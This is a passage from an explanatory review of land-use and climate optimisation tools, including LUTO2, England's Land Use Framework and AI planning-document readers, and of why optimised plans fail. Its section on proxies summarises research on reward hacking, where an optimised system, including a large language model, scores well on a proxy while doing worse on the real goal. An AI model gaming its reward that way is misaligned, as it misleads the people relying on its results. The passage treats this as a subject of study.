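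This is strong evidence that the surrogate can replace CICERO-SCM for these experiments. It is not evidence that the economic damage estimates are right or that countries would behave like the agents. The training data cover only 2015 to 2075 and variations around one middle scenario, so a plan with much faster emissions cuts would need a separate check.

### Finding the Doughnut

The other studies in this section try to balance the economy against carbon or temperature. The Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth, sets a minimum for each social need and a maximum for each environmental pressure, and the aim is to stay between them. In *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, Vrizzi and O'Neill (December 2025) tested whether simple machine learning could find the space between these limits in a model with one environmental and one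 social indicator. The program can change the level of consumption and how efficiently consumption improves people's lives.

For each pair of settings, the program runs the model and measures how far each indicator is above or below its threshold, averaged over time. If both are above, the score is the weighted sum of the two margins. If either is below, only the shortfalls count. The table uses equal weights and invented results.

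| Environmental margin | Social margin | Ordinary weighted sum | Doughnut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| +0.30 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

In the first row, the environmental surplus doesn't offset the social shortfall, so the score is a better measure than an ordinary weighted sum. But the third row scores higher than the second, even though its people are barely above the minimum, because once both thresholds are met, a gain on one indicator can offset a loss on the other. Vrizzi and O'Neill concede that this isn't strictly consistent with strong sustainability, on which the Doughnut is based, and say they are exploring other approaches. Averaging over time creates a similar problem within a single indicator, because good early years can offset a later collapse.

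The researchers first used a random forest to find the good settings from 500 sampled runs. It was right in 96.8% of tests, although always predicting "outside the Doughnut" would be right about 91% of the time. One tree in the forest put the highest acceptable consumption at 0.381. The environment in this model regrows logistically, like the fish stock in the previous section, so its fastest regrowth is 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.375, which is close to the tree's limit. Because the model is small enough to check by hand, the researchers use it to test the method before moving to COMPASS, a much larger economic model.

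They then trained a Q-learning agent to move from poor settings to good ones on a grid of 100 combinations. It reached the Doughnut and avoided barriers that the researchers had added to make the task harder. The discount factor mattered because the agent started far from any reward. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.1% of its value, compared with 11% at 0.8.

Each square on the grid is scored in a separate run, with consumption and efficiency held fixed, so the agent's route does not simulate an economy's transition. If the agent passes through a square where overconsumption destroys the environment, the next square's score comes from a run without that damage. A real economy would have to make the next change with whatever forests, soils and fish it had left. To test whether an economy could survive the route, the researchers would need to change the settings during one continuous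 run.

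## Australia and England: land-use models and AI tools in national planning

None of the studies of RL or evolutionary search in the earlier sections reports a government using the land-use plans it produced, though an agency could use such a program without publishing the fact. The tools closest to national land-use policy in Australia and England are of other kinds. In Australia, a university and a non-profit run an exact optimiser whose scenarios feed into public debate. In England, the government has published a national framework supported by spatial analysis and is testing AI that reads planning documents.

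### What LUTO2 optimises

The Land Use Trade-Offs model version 2 (LUTO2) comes from Deakin University and the Climateworks Centre, an independent non-profit within Monash University. It succeeds a model that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built between 2010 and 2015. *Australia's land use future* (van Schoten, Dolan and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the 2026 scenarios, explains that LUTO2 searches for the most cost-effective pattern of land use that meets a set of national targets. The model covers private farmland and leased crown land, about 60% of the country, in cells of 1.1 km².

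The model can assign each cell one or more uses from 28 categories of farm product and six kinds of planting or restoration. It can also add practices such as feed supplements that cut methane from cattle.

The user chooses one of two objectives. The first maximises total profit from farming and any payments for carbon or biodiversity. The second minimises cost, which van Schoten and colleagues describe in one sentence as the cost of changing land use and in another as the total cost of meeting demand and emissions limits.

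In the 2026 scenarios, carbon and nature enter as constraints. The main ones in the core scenario are:

- Farms must produce what a separate model expects Australians and export customers to want, based on trends in population, income, diet, waste and trade.
- Agriculture may emit 2,129 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 equivalent over 2025–2050, not counting energy use, and land must absorb a net 2,545 Mt. These figures come from AusTIMES, a model of the cheapest way to decarbonise the whole economy.
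- Restoration must be equivalent to 30% of "priority" degraded land by 2030 and 50% by 2050.
- Each river catchment must keep at least 60% of its natural water yield. Where it is already below that, nobody may extract more.

Project Resilience's basic system lacks LUTO2's food constraint, so it could turn fields into forest without limit. If LUTO2 converts a wheat field to trees, the wheat has to be grown elsewhere in Australia or yields have to rise. The demand forecast includes exports, so the model can't meet its carbon target by reducing them and shifting land clearing to other countries.

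The restoration target counts quality as well as area. Native plantings score 0.7 on a scale where undisturbed natural land scores 1, while single-species carbon forestry scores 0.12. If a cleared field scores 0.1, a hectare of native planting adds 0.6 of a hectare towards the target and a hectare of carbon forestry adds 0.02, so 30 hectares of carbon forestry count as much as one of native planting. This probably explains why native planting dominates the results below, even though the model assumes native planting costs more.

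The Australian government hasn't defined which degraded land has priority. The modellers ranked the land by its potential for biodiversity and took the top 15%.

### How it prices a change of land use

LUTO2 lists the cost of switching from each land use to every other. Switching to irrigated farming, for example, includes the price of a permanent water licence. The 2026 scenarios charge this cost in full when the change happens. Suppose that a change costs $2,000 a hectare and raises the yearly return by $200. If the cost is spread over 20 years without interest, it comes to $100 a year, and the change gains $100 a year. If it is charged at once, the change loses $1,800 in the first year. Van Schoten and colleagues say that charging the full cost upfront stops the model from switching land back and forth too often and reflects the financial barriers landowners face.

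Real landowners are still likely to change land use more slowly than the model projects. The model leaves out the minimum rate of return that many want before they commit to a change, and its core scenario doesn't limit how much land can switch in a year.

The model also treats carbon simply. It divides a planting's expected lifetime uptake evenly over 60 years and subtracts 11% for the risk of fire, so a planting expected to absorb 600 tonnes counts as 8.9 tonnes a year. The government's carbon credit scheme subtracts only 5% for 100-year plantings. Most trees grow fastest in their first 15 to 20 years, so the even rate probably understates what young plantings would absorb by 2050 and overstates what they would absorb later.

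### How the solver finds the plan

LUTO2 uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and its barrier method by default, according to the model's documentation as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *luto-2.0*. The method starts from a permitted plan and moves towards better ones, while a penalty that rises steeply near each limit keeps it from crossing. The solver gradually shrinks the penalty so it can approach the best plan even if that plan lies at a limit. It also calculates a bound that no permitted plan can beat, and stops when its plan is within a small tolerance of that bound.

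The speed and the proof depend on how simply the model describes the land. For instance, LUTO2 can lower the biodiversity priority of poorly connected cells, but it takes the connections from existing maps. As van Schoten and colleagues describe the calculation, a new grove doesn't raise the value of the cell beside it. The Lake Malawi agent's reward did include a bonus for this kind of effect, although its weights were arbitrary.

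### The 2026 results

According to the summary of the main report, Climateworks Centre's *Australia's land use future*, native planting on 11.6 million hectares, less than 3% of the land the model can change, could absorb 109 Mt of CO2 a year by 2050. That averages 9.4 tonnes of CO2 per hectare a year, or about 2.6 tonnes of carbon. Planting along rivers and other sources of absorption would bring the total to 127 Mt a year. New farm technology would cut agricultural emissions by another 12.1 Mt a year. All of these figures come from simulations.

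In a second scenario, the modellers assumed that the country restores 67% more degraded land, widening the priority land from the top 15% to the top 25%. They found that land-based carbon uptake then rises by 40%, to 178 Mt a year, while farms still meet demand. Van Schoten and colleagues warn against using this extra carbon to justify smaller cuts in fossil fuel emissions, because fire or drought can release the carbon stored in trees, whereas fossil carbon would otherwise have stayed underground.

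Like Project Resilience, LUTO2 gives a policy no credit for preventing land clearing. It also leaves public and Indigenous land unchanged and starts from a map of 2010 land use. Van Schoten and colleagues present the scenarios as ways to reach chosen targets, and say they are neither forecasts nor advice for individual properties.

### What a fairer spread costs

The cheapest plan may put most of the new forest in a few regions. To test an alternative, the modellers reran the core scenario with a rule that no new non-farm land use could cover more than 5% of the modelled land in any of Australia's natural resource management regions. The cumulative transition cost rose by 10%, and the plan used more mixed systems such as agroforestry, where trees and farming share a paddock.

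If the core plan cost $10 billion to carry out, the more even plan would cost $11 billion. A minister could reasonably decide to pay the extra 10% so that a few districts don't have to do most of the work. Project Resilience's system can't produce a figure like that 10%.

The 10% increase in transition costs is the full cost of the cap only if the model was minimising those costs. If it was maximising profit, the cost of the cap is the lost profit, which includes the higher transition costs. Neither measure includes what a town loses when its grain depot closes, which is one reason for wanting a more even spread.

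The cap is also fairly loose. It applies to each land use separately, so a region could reach 5% on all six kinds of planting and restoration. That may be why agroforestry increased, since the model can assign land to it once native planting reaches its limit. And 5% of the land in the model is more than 20 million hectares, nearly twice the area of native planting in the headline result. A cap of 3% would leave almost no room to choose good sites, even before allowing for land too dry for trees, and would probably cost much more. A curve showing the cost at several caps would be useful in a negotiation, and producing it only takes more runs of the same model.

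### How close LUTO2 comes to government

Work from the LUTO family of models has been an input to official analysis in Australia, but the government does not use LUTO2 to make decisions. The closest link to government is a supply curve, an estimate of how much carbon the land could absorb at each price per tonne. Van Schoten and colleagues report that a related model, LUTO-C, produced the curve they used, and that the Treasury and CSIRO assumed the same curve in their recent modelling. The Australian Treasury (2025) used its modelling to compare three scenarios for reaching net zero emissions.

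ABARES, the government's agricultural research bureau, followed up the Treasury's projection in *Sequestration on Agricultural Land*. It estimates that absorbing 119 Mt would take about 18 million hectares of projects by 2050, or 4% of agricultural land, and would affect farm revenue by about 2.1%. The area is larger than LUTO2's 11.6 million hectares partly because it includes areas of native forest regrowth and farms that keep some of the land in production. ABARES states that its scenarios do not represent government policy.

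### The modelling behind England's Land Use Framework

In the press release for *Australia's land use future* (2026), Climateworks calls for a national land-use framework and points to the United Kingdom as a country that is establishing one. England's framework came out on 18 March 2026 after many delays, according to Carbon Brief's *What England's new land use framework means for climate, nature and food* (2026). In *The Land Use Framework for England* (2026), the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) claims to present the "most sophisticated analysis of land use change in England to date" and concludes that the country has enough land for its goals on housing, food, energy and nature.

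Defra's *Land Use Consultation Analytical Annex* (2025) sets out the analysis, which starts from targets that the government had already adopted:

1. The analysts listed the targets that need land. One is to create or restore more than 500,000 hectares of wildlife-rich habitat outside protected sites by 2042, and another is to bring tree and woodland cover to 16.5% of England by 2050.
2. They translated each target into types of change, such as planting trees or restoring peat.
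3. They estimated the total at no less than 1.6 million hectares by 2050, roughly an eighth of England.
4. They mapped which land suits which uses, how climate change may alter that, and where several uses compete or could coexist.
5. They used a survey and local workshops to study why landowners change what they do.

Defra has since revised the figures for newer targets. The annex estimates how much land the targets need and where it might be, whereas LUTO2 searches for the arrangement that costs least. A country can have enough land for all its targets and still choose an expensive or unfair way to meet them. The framework does mention "spatial optimisation modelling", but in a quotation from the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, which told the consultation that such modelling suggests UK land use is far from the best possible for food and timber, nature or carbon.

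Critics doubt that the national totals will settle local disputes. Bailey (2026), in *Land use framework critique*, published by the Sussex branch of the countryside charity CPRE, argues that one field can't be a solar farm, a wildlife corridor, a food-growing area and a housing site all at once. Bailey also warns that talk of spatial optimisation could provide political cover. *A Land Use Framework for England*, from the national charity, praises the data but finds no method for assessing and managing trade-offs, and no new funding. An optimiser would supply such a method, but someone would still have to choose its objective.

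### What the 2026 actions commit the government to

The framework informs decisions but doesn't bind anyone. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Land Use Framework for England and its implications for the planning regime* that the framework's principles are not meant to be a "material consideration", a factor that planners must weigh when deciding an application. Defra plans to update the framework every five years.

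The commitments are in Defra's list of actions, *Land Use Framework* (2026), which it updated in July. The firmest ones are about maps and data, and the first ten actions on the list were all still in progress:

- A new Land Use Unit in Defra will produce a single map of the department's national spatial priorities. The published version will be an online map that adds housing, infrastructure and growth. Defra specifies that it "will not prescribe land uses".
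- Defra will publish figures for the land-use change that each region needs to meet national goals on the environment, climate and food.
- It will assess how 2°C and 4°C of warming would affect land use.
- The government will set national spatial priorities for infrastructure in 2027.

Other actions are much weaker. Defra will "consider options" for guidance on how regional plans could use the framework's data, and "continue to explore" how those plans interact with the Strategic Spatial Energy Plan. That energy plan, due in autumn 2027, comes closest to what LUTO2 does. It is intended to "spatially optimise" sites for generating and storing energy across Great Britain, while taking account of society and the environment. It covers energy infrastructure, so it is not designed to choose between a forest and a wheat field.

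Some data are already public. Defra's *Land Use Framework publications* (2026) announces open access to the national soil map and an updated map of farmland quality. The farm consultancy Andersons reports in *Land Use Framework* that Defra is also working with the Land Registry on free maps of who owns the larger properties. These maps would help anyone, inside or outside government, who wanted to build an English LUTO2. For now, where the priority map shows a valley as good for both food and habitat, local and regional bodies and the landowner will still choose between them.

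### AI tools that read planning documents

English planning offices are using AI for a different purpose. In June 2026, the government announced two tools. The first, Augmented Planning Decisions, is a prototype that the housing ministry is developing with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the AI company Faculty. Councils in Barnet, Camden and Dorset are testing it on householder applications, such as loft conversions. It sorts the applications, summarises key information and drafts an initial assessment. Inside Housing reports that the aim is to cut the average time for these applications from eight weeks to four, and that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment. The government plans to offer the tool nationally from 2027.

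The second tool, Extract, turns old planning documents into digital data and is now available to every council in England. According to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*, language models, including Google's Gemini, first find the dates, places and decisions in the text, and image software then traces the boundaries on the map. Computer Weekly expects the tool to save the average council about 255 hours of work. If that figure is yearly, England's 300 or so councils would save around 80,000 hours a year, about a third of the 250,000 that Inside Housing says officers spend checking these documents.

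Neither tool searches for a land-use policy. Augmented Planning Decisions helps officers apply councils' adopted policies to individual planning applications, and it does not score alternative plans for a district. A good result for the prototype would show that language models can handle paperwork, but it would not be evidence about whether RL can allocate land.

Extract could matter indirectly, because an optimiser needs data on where building or planting is off limits, and many of those boundaries exist only on paper. But if the software traced a boundary wrongly, the optimiser would apply the wrong constraint with no allowance for error. Geoff Keal, whose company runs England's online application portal, similarly says that the assessment tools can do little with incomplete applications.

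### Exact optimisation or reinforcement learning?

For a government, the main advantage of an exact solver is that it can compare plans reliably. When LUTO2's costs rise by 10% under the regional cap, the cap is the likely cause, because the solver proves that each plan is very close to the best for its own problem. RL provides no such proof, and at Lake Malawi, PPO gained 34% less than a simple greedy method on the same score. If a planner trained one agent with a cap and one without, a 10% difference between their results could easily come from the training.

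An exact solver can also prove that no plan meets all the targets, which a government would want to know before promising that it has enough land. When an RL agent misses the targets, the planner can't tell whether they conflict or the agent learned badly. National limits are also harder to enforce in RL than local ones. A program can stop an agent from building beside a lake by checking one cell, but whether the country grows enough wheat depends on all the cells together.

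The proof covers only the problem given to the solver. LUTO2 runs in five-year steps by default, and if a solver handles one step at a time, every step can be optimal even when the whole path is not. For example, the cheapest plan for 2030 might put permanent forest on land that farms will need in 2050. Solving all the years together avoids this but makes the problem much larger.

The exact method has a limited advantage in transparency. LUTO2's code is open, and critics can find and change its limits on water, emissions and biodiversity. They can also dispute its wheat forecasts and water limits in a way that they can't dispute a neural network's weights. However, running the model requires a Gurobi licence, and the input data, about 40 gigabytes, include sensitive records and are available only on request. Van Schoten and colleagues also say that local changes often result from shifts across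 the whole national system, so a farmer who asks why the plan puts trees on a particular field may not get a satisfying answer.

The case for RL is stronger when the future is uncertain. Users of an exact model usually plan for one future at a time, then repeat the run with other assumptions. The 2026 core scenario uses a single warming pathway and the median fire risk, while CSIRO ran the original model on 648 scenarios, according to CSIRO's *Land Use Trade-Offs (LUTO) Model*. Repeated runs show how much the answer varies, but they can miss a good compromise. In this invented example, the numbers are each plan's value to a district, and the two futures are equally likely.

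| Plan | Wet future | Dry future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated crops | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Grazing | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Mixed farming with trees | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Optimizing for the wet future alone gives irrigated crops, and optimizing for the dry one alone gives grazing. Neither gives mixed farming, which has the best average across the two. An exact solver can find mixed farming through stochastic programming, which combines both futures into one problem, but the problem grows with every future added. With 648 futures and more than 3 million cells, it could become too large to solve. Training an RL agent on many random futures avoids this, and the agent could learn to prefer mixed farming if the training works.

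A trained decision rule can also respond to events, such as a drought that kills new plantings, whereas LUTO2 produces a schedule. This advantage may be small for land use. Forests grow over decades, so a government could correct much of its plan in time by solving its model again with new data every five years, the interval at which Defra plans to update its framework. The advantage matters more in a fishery, where the stock can fall suddenly.

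None of the studies described here compares an RL agent trained on a national land-use model with the exact solution. LUTO2 would suit such a test. Researchers could first run the agent and the solver on a single known future to measure exactly how far the agent falls short. They could then add random droughts and fires to test whether the agent's ability to respond makes up the difference.

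## How optimised plans go wrong

A plan can score well in a simulation and still turn out badly on real land. The table shows what the main systems described so far measure and leave out. The last column lists any check made outside the model that scored the plan. None of the research teams reports carrying out a plan in the real world.

| System | What stands for carbon | What stands for economic cost | What it leaves out | Check outside the model |
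|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Resilience (land use) | A surrogate's estimate of lifetime emissions | Percentage of land changed | Farm income, habitats, fire, timing | None reported |
| Hangzhou | Emissions from buildings and travel | Nothing | Land prices, displaced residents | None reported |
| Lake Malawi | Nothing directly; ecosystem service value may include some | Nothing | Fish species, the cost of new farming methods | None reported |
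| CAPTAIN (restoration) | Share of lost carbon regained | Travel time, elevation and crop value | Displaced farming, age of trees | None reported |
| Fishing quotas | Nothing | Nothing; the reward is the catch | Fishing costs, jobs, other species | Comparison with the history of Argentine hake |
| AYS | Carbon in the air | Minimum level of world output | Limits on minerals, land and labour | None reported |
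| JUSTICE | Global temperature | Global net output | Harm without a market price, land-use choices | None reported |
| LUTO2 | Uptake by new plantings, less 11% for fire | Cost of changing land use, or lost profit | Prevented clearing, the returns landowners demand | None reported |

Plans from these systems can fail in four ways. A higher score may stop meaning a better result, the search may favour plans that score well only because of errors in the model, people may respond in ways the model doesn't include, and stored carbon may escape.

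### When a higher score stops meaning a better result

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

Machine-learning researchers study a version of this problem called reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a measure a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the real goal under an existing decision rule, such as ordinary human driving. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a rule optimised for the proxy does worse on the real goal than the existing rule. For example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter journey times. But a program might raise the average by holding a few cars at a junction so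 that the others can drive faster, and total travel time could rise. In simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and blood sugar control, the correlation held under the existing rule but broke down when the researchers optimised the proxy.

Under landowners' current practices, changing less land may well mean less disruption, but this relationship weakens once a search for land-use plans favours productive fields.

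Reward hacking is common in experiments, though not universal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) cites earlier tests in which it occurred in 5 of 9 settings, and warns that it can appear suddenly as optimisation improves. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that Goodhart's law held in a wide range of environments.

More recent theory helps explain when a proxy is safe to optimise. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the true goal plus an error:

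M = G + ξ

M is the score, G is the true result and ξ is the error. How G changes among plans with higher and higher M depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

If both G and ξ follow a bell curve, and G varies more than ξ, the true result keeps improving as the score rises. The share of the apparent gain that is real approaches:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the true result, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if good plans tend to get overestimates. With a = 9, b = 4 and c = 0, about 69% of the gain is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. The score no longer helps to rank the plans with the very best scores, but those plans are still good.

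The outcome is much worse when the score occasionally contains enormous errors and these tend to occur with bad plans. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, demanding a score twice as high can cut the expected true result to a quarter, and the result approaches its minimum as the score rises. They call this the strong case. Earlier studies found a weaker case, in which large errors are unrelated to the true result and the result stops improving before it reaches its best value.

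A planner would therefore need to know how large the model's worst errors are and whether they coincide with bad plans. The planner can't learn either from the average error of Project Resilience's surrogate, which is 0.050 tC/ha. The surrogate makes some large errors, including in its estimates for Australian desert and Siberia, but nobody has published how these errors are distributed over the land that the system can change.

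A more basic problem is leaving something out of the score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent must under-invest in any aspect of quality that its evaluation omits. Every system in the table omits something, so this problem applies to all of them. The harm depends on how strongly what is omitted conflicts with the score. Omitting fishing costs may matter little when fish are plentiful. At Lake Malawi, however, a score that ignored where each land use was placed led to sprawl.

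Even a score with the right parts can become unbalanced. Yao raised the value of crops but kept the weights on the spatial terms the same, although crops already had the largest bonus for adjoining cells. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* leaves open whether the weights should have changed too.

### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose 100 plans would each save 10 tC/ha, and a model estimates these savings with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 tC/ha. About two thirds of the estimates will be between 8 and 12 tC/ha, but the plan with the highest estimate will appear to save about 15 tC/ha, because the largest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations.

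| Plans compared | Apparent saving of the best-looking plan | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 17.7 | 10 |

When an optimiser chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the model's errors average zero over all the plans. This bias is called the optimiser's curse, and it grows with the number of plans.

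Searching still helps when some plans are better than others. Suppose the true savings also vary, with an average of 10 tC/ha and a standard deviation of 3. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears to save about 19 tC/ha but actually saves about 16.3. It is a good choice, but its advantage over the average plan is about 6.3 tC/ha rather than the 9 that the model predicts.

A planner who knows these two standard deviations can easily correct for the error. The true differences have a variance of 9 and the errors a variance of 4, so the planner should count only 9/13 of the apparent advantage. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of error regressional and describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, but cautions that the correction is reliable only if the planner's assumptions allow for the truth.

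The correction is much less reliable when the search reaches plans unlike those on which the model has been tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey about language models, explains that strong optimisation pushes a system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Project Resilience's search does the same when it recommends large land-use changes, and the surrogate's errors for such changes could all be in the same direction.

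Project Resilience is probably the most exposed to this problem, because its search scored roughly 10,000 candidates on a learned surrogate. The effect may be smaller than the last row of the table suggests, since the surrogate makes many of the same errors on related candidates.

LUTO2's exact solver is also vulnerable to errors in the data. Because it finds the cheapest permitted plan, it will tend to put trees on the cells where the data understate the cost. At Lake Malawi, the errors affect whole land types instead of single cells. If the value for built land is too high, the agent favours buildings everywhere, which is at least easy to see on a map.

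### People respond to the plan

Most of these simulators change land use directly. In Project Resilience, Hangzhou, Lake Malawi and CAPTAIN, every owner follows the plan, and the plan has no effects elsewhere. In the fishing models, boats catch exactly the quota.

Leakage can cancel much of a plan's benefit. Suppose a plan turns 1,000 hectares of cropland into forest and saves 80 tC/ha, or 80,000 tonnes of carbon. The harvest falls, prices rise, and farmers elsewhere clear 300 hectares of older forest, which releases 120 tC/ha, or 36,000 tonnes. The real saving is then 44,000 tonnes. If they cleared 667 hectares, the saving would be about zero.

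Leakage has been measured within farms. In Chile, smallholders who expanded their plantations with government subsidies reduced the area of native forest on their own properties. A record of the subsidised plots alone would show only the new trees. This evidence does not cover crops that move to another region or country. That kind of leakage is harder to measure because the farmer who clears new land may be responding to a higher price without knowing about the plan that raised it.

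LUTO2's food constraint accounts for displaced crops, but the model still assumes that landowners make the changes the plan calls for. In RICE-N, by contrast, regions choose how to respond to each other's climate policies.

### Stored carbon can escape

Fire, drought and later clearing can release the carbon that a plan is credited with saving. Young and colleagues cite research finding that drought-related fires have counteracted the fall in deforestation emissions in the Amazon this century, but their system leaves out fire.

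Even a low annual risk of fire adds up over decades. If a forest has a 1% chance of burning each year, its chance of surviving 40 years without a fire is 67%. If a plan credits that forest with 80 tC/ha, the expected amount is only about 54 tC/ha, assuming that a fire releases all the carbon and nothing grows back. Many forests do grow back, so this estimate is pessimistic for a single site. But one drought can lead to fires in many forests in the same year, so a country can't rely on its losses being close to the average.

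Harvesting has a similar effect. Timber plantation owners regularly fell and replant their trees, so the land alternates between full forest and very little tree cover. In Chile's Los Ríos region, a native rainforest holds an average of 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while a nearby plantation averages 37 over its cycle of planting and felling. The plantation figure excludes carbon that remains in timber products.

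CAPTAIN's plans are also vulnerable to later disturbance, because its restored cells stay undisturbed for the rest of the simulation. LUTO2's deduction for fire could be right on average but too small in a very bad decade for fires.

### Chile's tree-planting subsidies

Chile paid landowners to plant trees from 1974 to 2012 under Decree Law 701. The subsidy covered 75% of the cost of planting, and the law permanently protected planted land from expropriation. The law became a model for policies in Argentina, Ecuador, Colombia, Uruguay and Paraguay. It included some restrictions on using the subsidy on land with native forest, but the state enforced them poorly. Some owners got around them by temporarily converting native forest to farmland and then planting trees.

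Researchers later estimated what the subsidy had changed. They used satellite maps from 1986, 2001 and 2011 to follow about 112,000 points in central and southern Chile, and fitted a model of how landowners' choices depended on the profits from timber, farming and firewood. They then simulated the period 1,000 times under each of three conditions: the subsidy as it operated, no subsidy, and a subsidy that landowners could not use to replace native forest. The estimated effect depends on these simulations as well as the mapped changes, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the subsidy.

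| Effect compared with no subsidy, 1986–2011 | Subsidy as it operated | Native forest fully excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations | +42,000 ha | +29,000 ha |
| Native forest | −12,000 ha | −2,000 ha |
| Farmland | −21,000 ha | −19,000 ha |
| Carbon above ground | −46,000 t (± 87,000) | +573,000 t (± 84,000) |

The subsidy increased total tree cover by about 29,000 hectares, but the researchers estimated a small loss of carbon, with a margin of error that includes zero. About 30% of the additional plantation area replaced native forest. Based on the Los Ríos figures, each hectare replaced loses 109 tonnes above ground, and owners would have to plant almost three hectares of bare land to make up for it. In central Chile, however, intensively managed plantations can hold more carbon than the dry native forest.

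Most of the planting would have happened without the subsidy. Plantations expanded by about 1.27 million hectares in the simulation with the subsidy, and the payments caused only 3.3% of that expansion. The state paid an average of $447 per hectare planted, or roughly $13,600 for each hectare that would not otherwise have been planted.

Other evidence suggests that the payments had a larger effect on recipients. *Forest plantation subsidies* (España, Arriagada and colleagues, 2022) compared participants with similar landowners over 1998–2013 and found that the subsidy increased participants' forested area by about 13%. The two results are hard to compare because they cover different years, and one is a share of all new plantations while the other is growth on participants' land. If the subsidy caused more planting than the simulation suggests, it may also have caused more loss of native forest.

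The simulation has other limits. It counts only carbon above ground and holds timber prices fixed. The researchers had no records of which properties received the subsidy, so they treated it like any other increase in the profit from forestry.

No algorithm chose where Chile planted trees, so the case cannot show whether optimisation makes such failures more or less likely. An optimiser with an accurate carbon map might have done better, because the map would have shown that planting would replace 146 tonnes of carbon with 37. But Project Resilience might not have detected the problem, because its eight land categories include no separate class for timber plantations. LUTO2 does distinguish native planting from carbon forestry.

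When a land-use optimiser recommends 1,000 hectares of forest, it counts all 1,000 as a gain from the plan. But if a government used a subsidy like Chile's to get them planted, most of the money could go to landowners who would have planted anyway, and some of the trees could replace native forest. The optimiser's estimate would include neither effect.

### Human planners also use proxies

Policies designed without a computer can also reward the wrong thing. Chile's officials paid for hectares of planted trees, which were easy to count but only loosely connected to carbon. Conservation agencies have a similar problem with protected areas. Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023) note in *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* that an area may be officially protected without being well resourced or effectively managed. *Power and accountability in reinforcement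 learning applications to environmental policy*, which is critical of RL, concedes that decisions made by people could have similar problems.

The optimiser's curse affects people as well. A minister who picks the plan with the highest estimate from three equally good ones, with the same errors as before, will on average expect 11.7 tC/ha and get 10. If a computer picks from 10,000 such plans, the estimate will average 17.7 tC/ha, but the result will still be 10.

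The failures of optimised plans are no argument for trusting unaided judgement. But a computer search usually considers far more options and moves further from current practice, which makes these errors larger. A human planner may also reject an absurd plan for reasons that the score leaves out. Finding out which approach does better overall would require carrying out both kinds of plan on comparable land and measuring the results, which none of the studies described here has done.

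### Which safeguards address which failure

Hard constraints work best when designers already know what the objective leaves out. In Chile, the estimated effect on carbon would have changed from a small loss to a gain of 573,000 tonnes if no subsidy had gone to replacing native forest. A constraint has to be enforceable on the ground, and in a simulation it has to be strict enough to rule out some plans. The Lake Malawi limit on lost evapotranspiration was so loose that no plan could break it. Laidlaw and colleagues add that constraints only shift the difficulty from specifying the right reward to specifying the right limits.

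Constraints don't protect against errors in the model that checks them. Suppose a river catchment must keep 60% of its natural water yield, and the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The cheapest plan will often sit exactly at the limit, where it has a roughly even chance of breaking the limit in reality. Requiring 63.3% in the model would reduce that chance to about 5% for any one plan. The extra margin raises the cost, and a search over many plans would need a larger margin.

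The most direct check for the optimiser's curse is to re-score the chosen plan in an independent simulator. In the example of 100 equal plans, the winner's estimated saving would on average be 10 tC/ha in a second model with unrelated errors, instead of 15. The planner should not then re-score all 100 plans and choose again by the average of the two models, because the new winner's estimated saving would still be too high, at about 13.5 tC/ha.

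The second simulator also has to be independent of the first. Running Project Resilience's plans through BLUE would not reveal errors in BLUE, so running them through one of the other three bookkeeping models used for the Global Carbon Budget would be a stronger test. Lassen and colleagues' check against their original climate simulator has the same limitation. No bookkeeping carbon model would reveal that farmers had moved elsewhere.

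Several models can also score the plans together during the search. If four models have unrelated errors, averaging their scores halves the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 1, and the top-scoring plan of 100 equally good ones appears to save 12.5 tC/ha. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the top-scoring plan appears to save 14 tC/ha, so most of the bias remains. Surrogates that all learned from BLUE will probably have correlated errors. Training a fishing agent on many ecological models applies the same idea to RL.

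Combining models into an ensemble also requires knowing where each one is reliable. Project Resilience's neural network for western Europe has an average error of 0.025 tC/ha there, about half that of the global network. Over the whole world, its error is 0.334 tC/ha, nearly seven times the global network's. A simple average of regional models could therefore do worse than one global model. The project's software can instead weight models by their confidence, but the team has not yet tested this for land use. The search could also avoid plans for which the models' predictions differ widely.

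A limit on departure from past practice addresses the danger of moving beyond the data. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new rule's behaviour departs from the existing rule's. They compare how often each rule reaches a situation and takes a given action there, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. Their preferred measure of the difference is the chi-squared divergence:

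χ² = sum of (p − q)² / q

Here q is how often something happens under the existing rule, and p is how often it happens under the new one. Suppose the existing rule has made large changes in 1% of map cells. A plan that makes them in 5% of cells has a divergence of 0.16, and one that makes them in 20% has a divergence of 3.6, about 23 times as much. This measure penalises rare actions heavily because the planner has little evidence about them.

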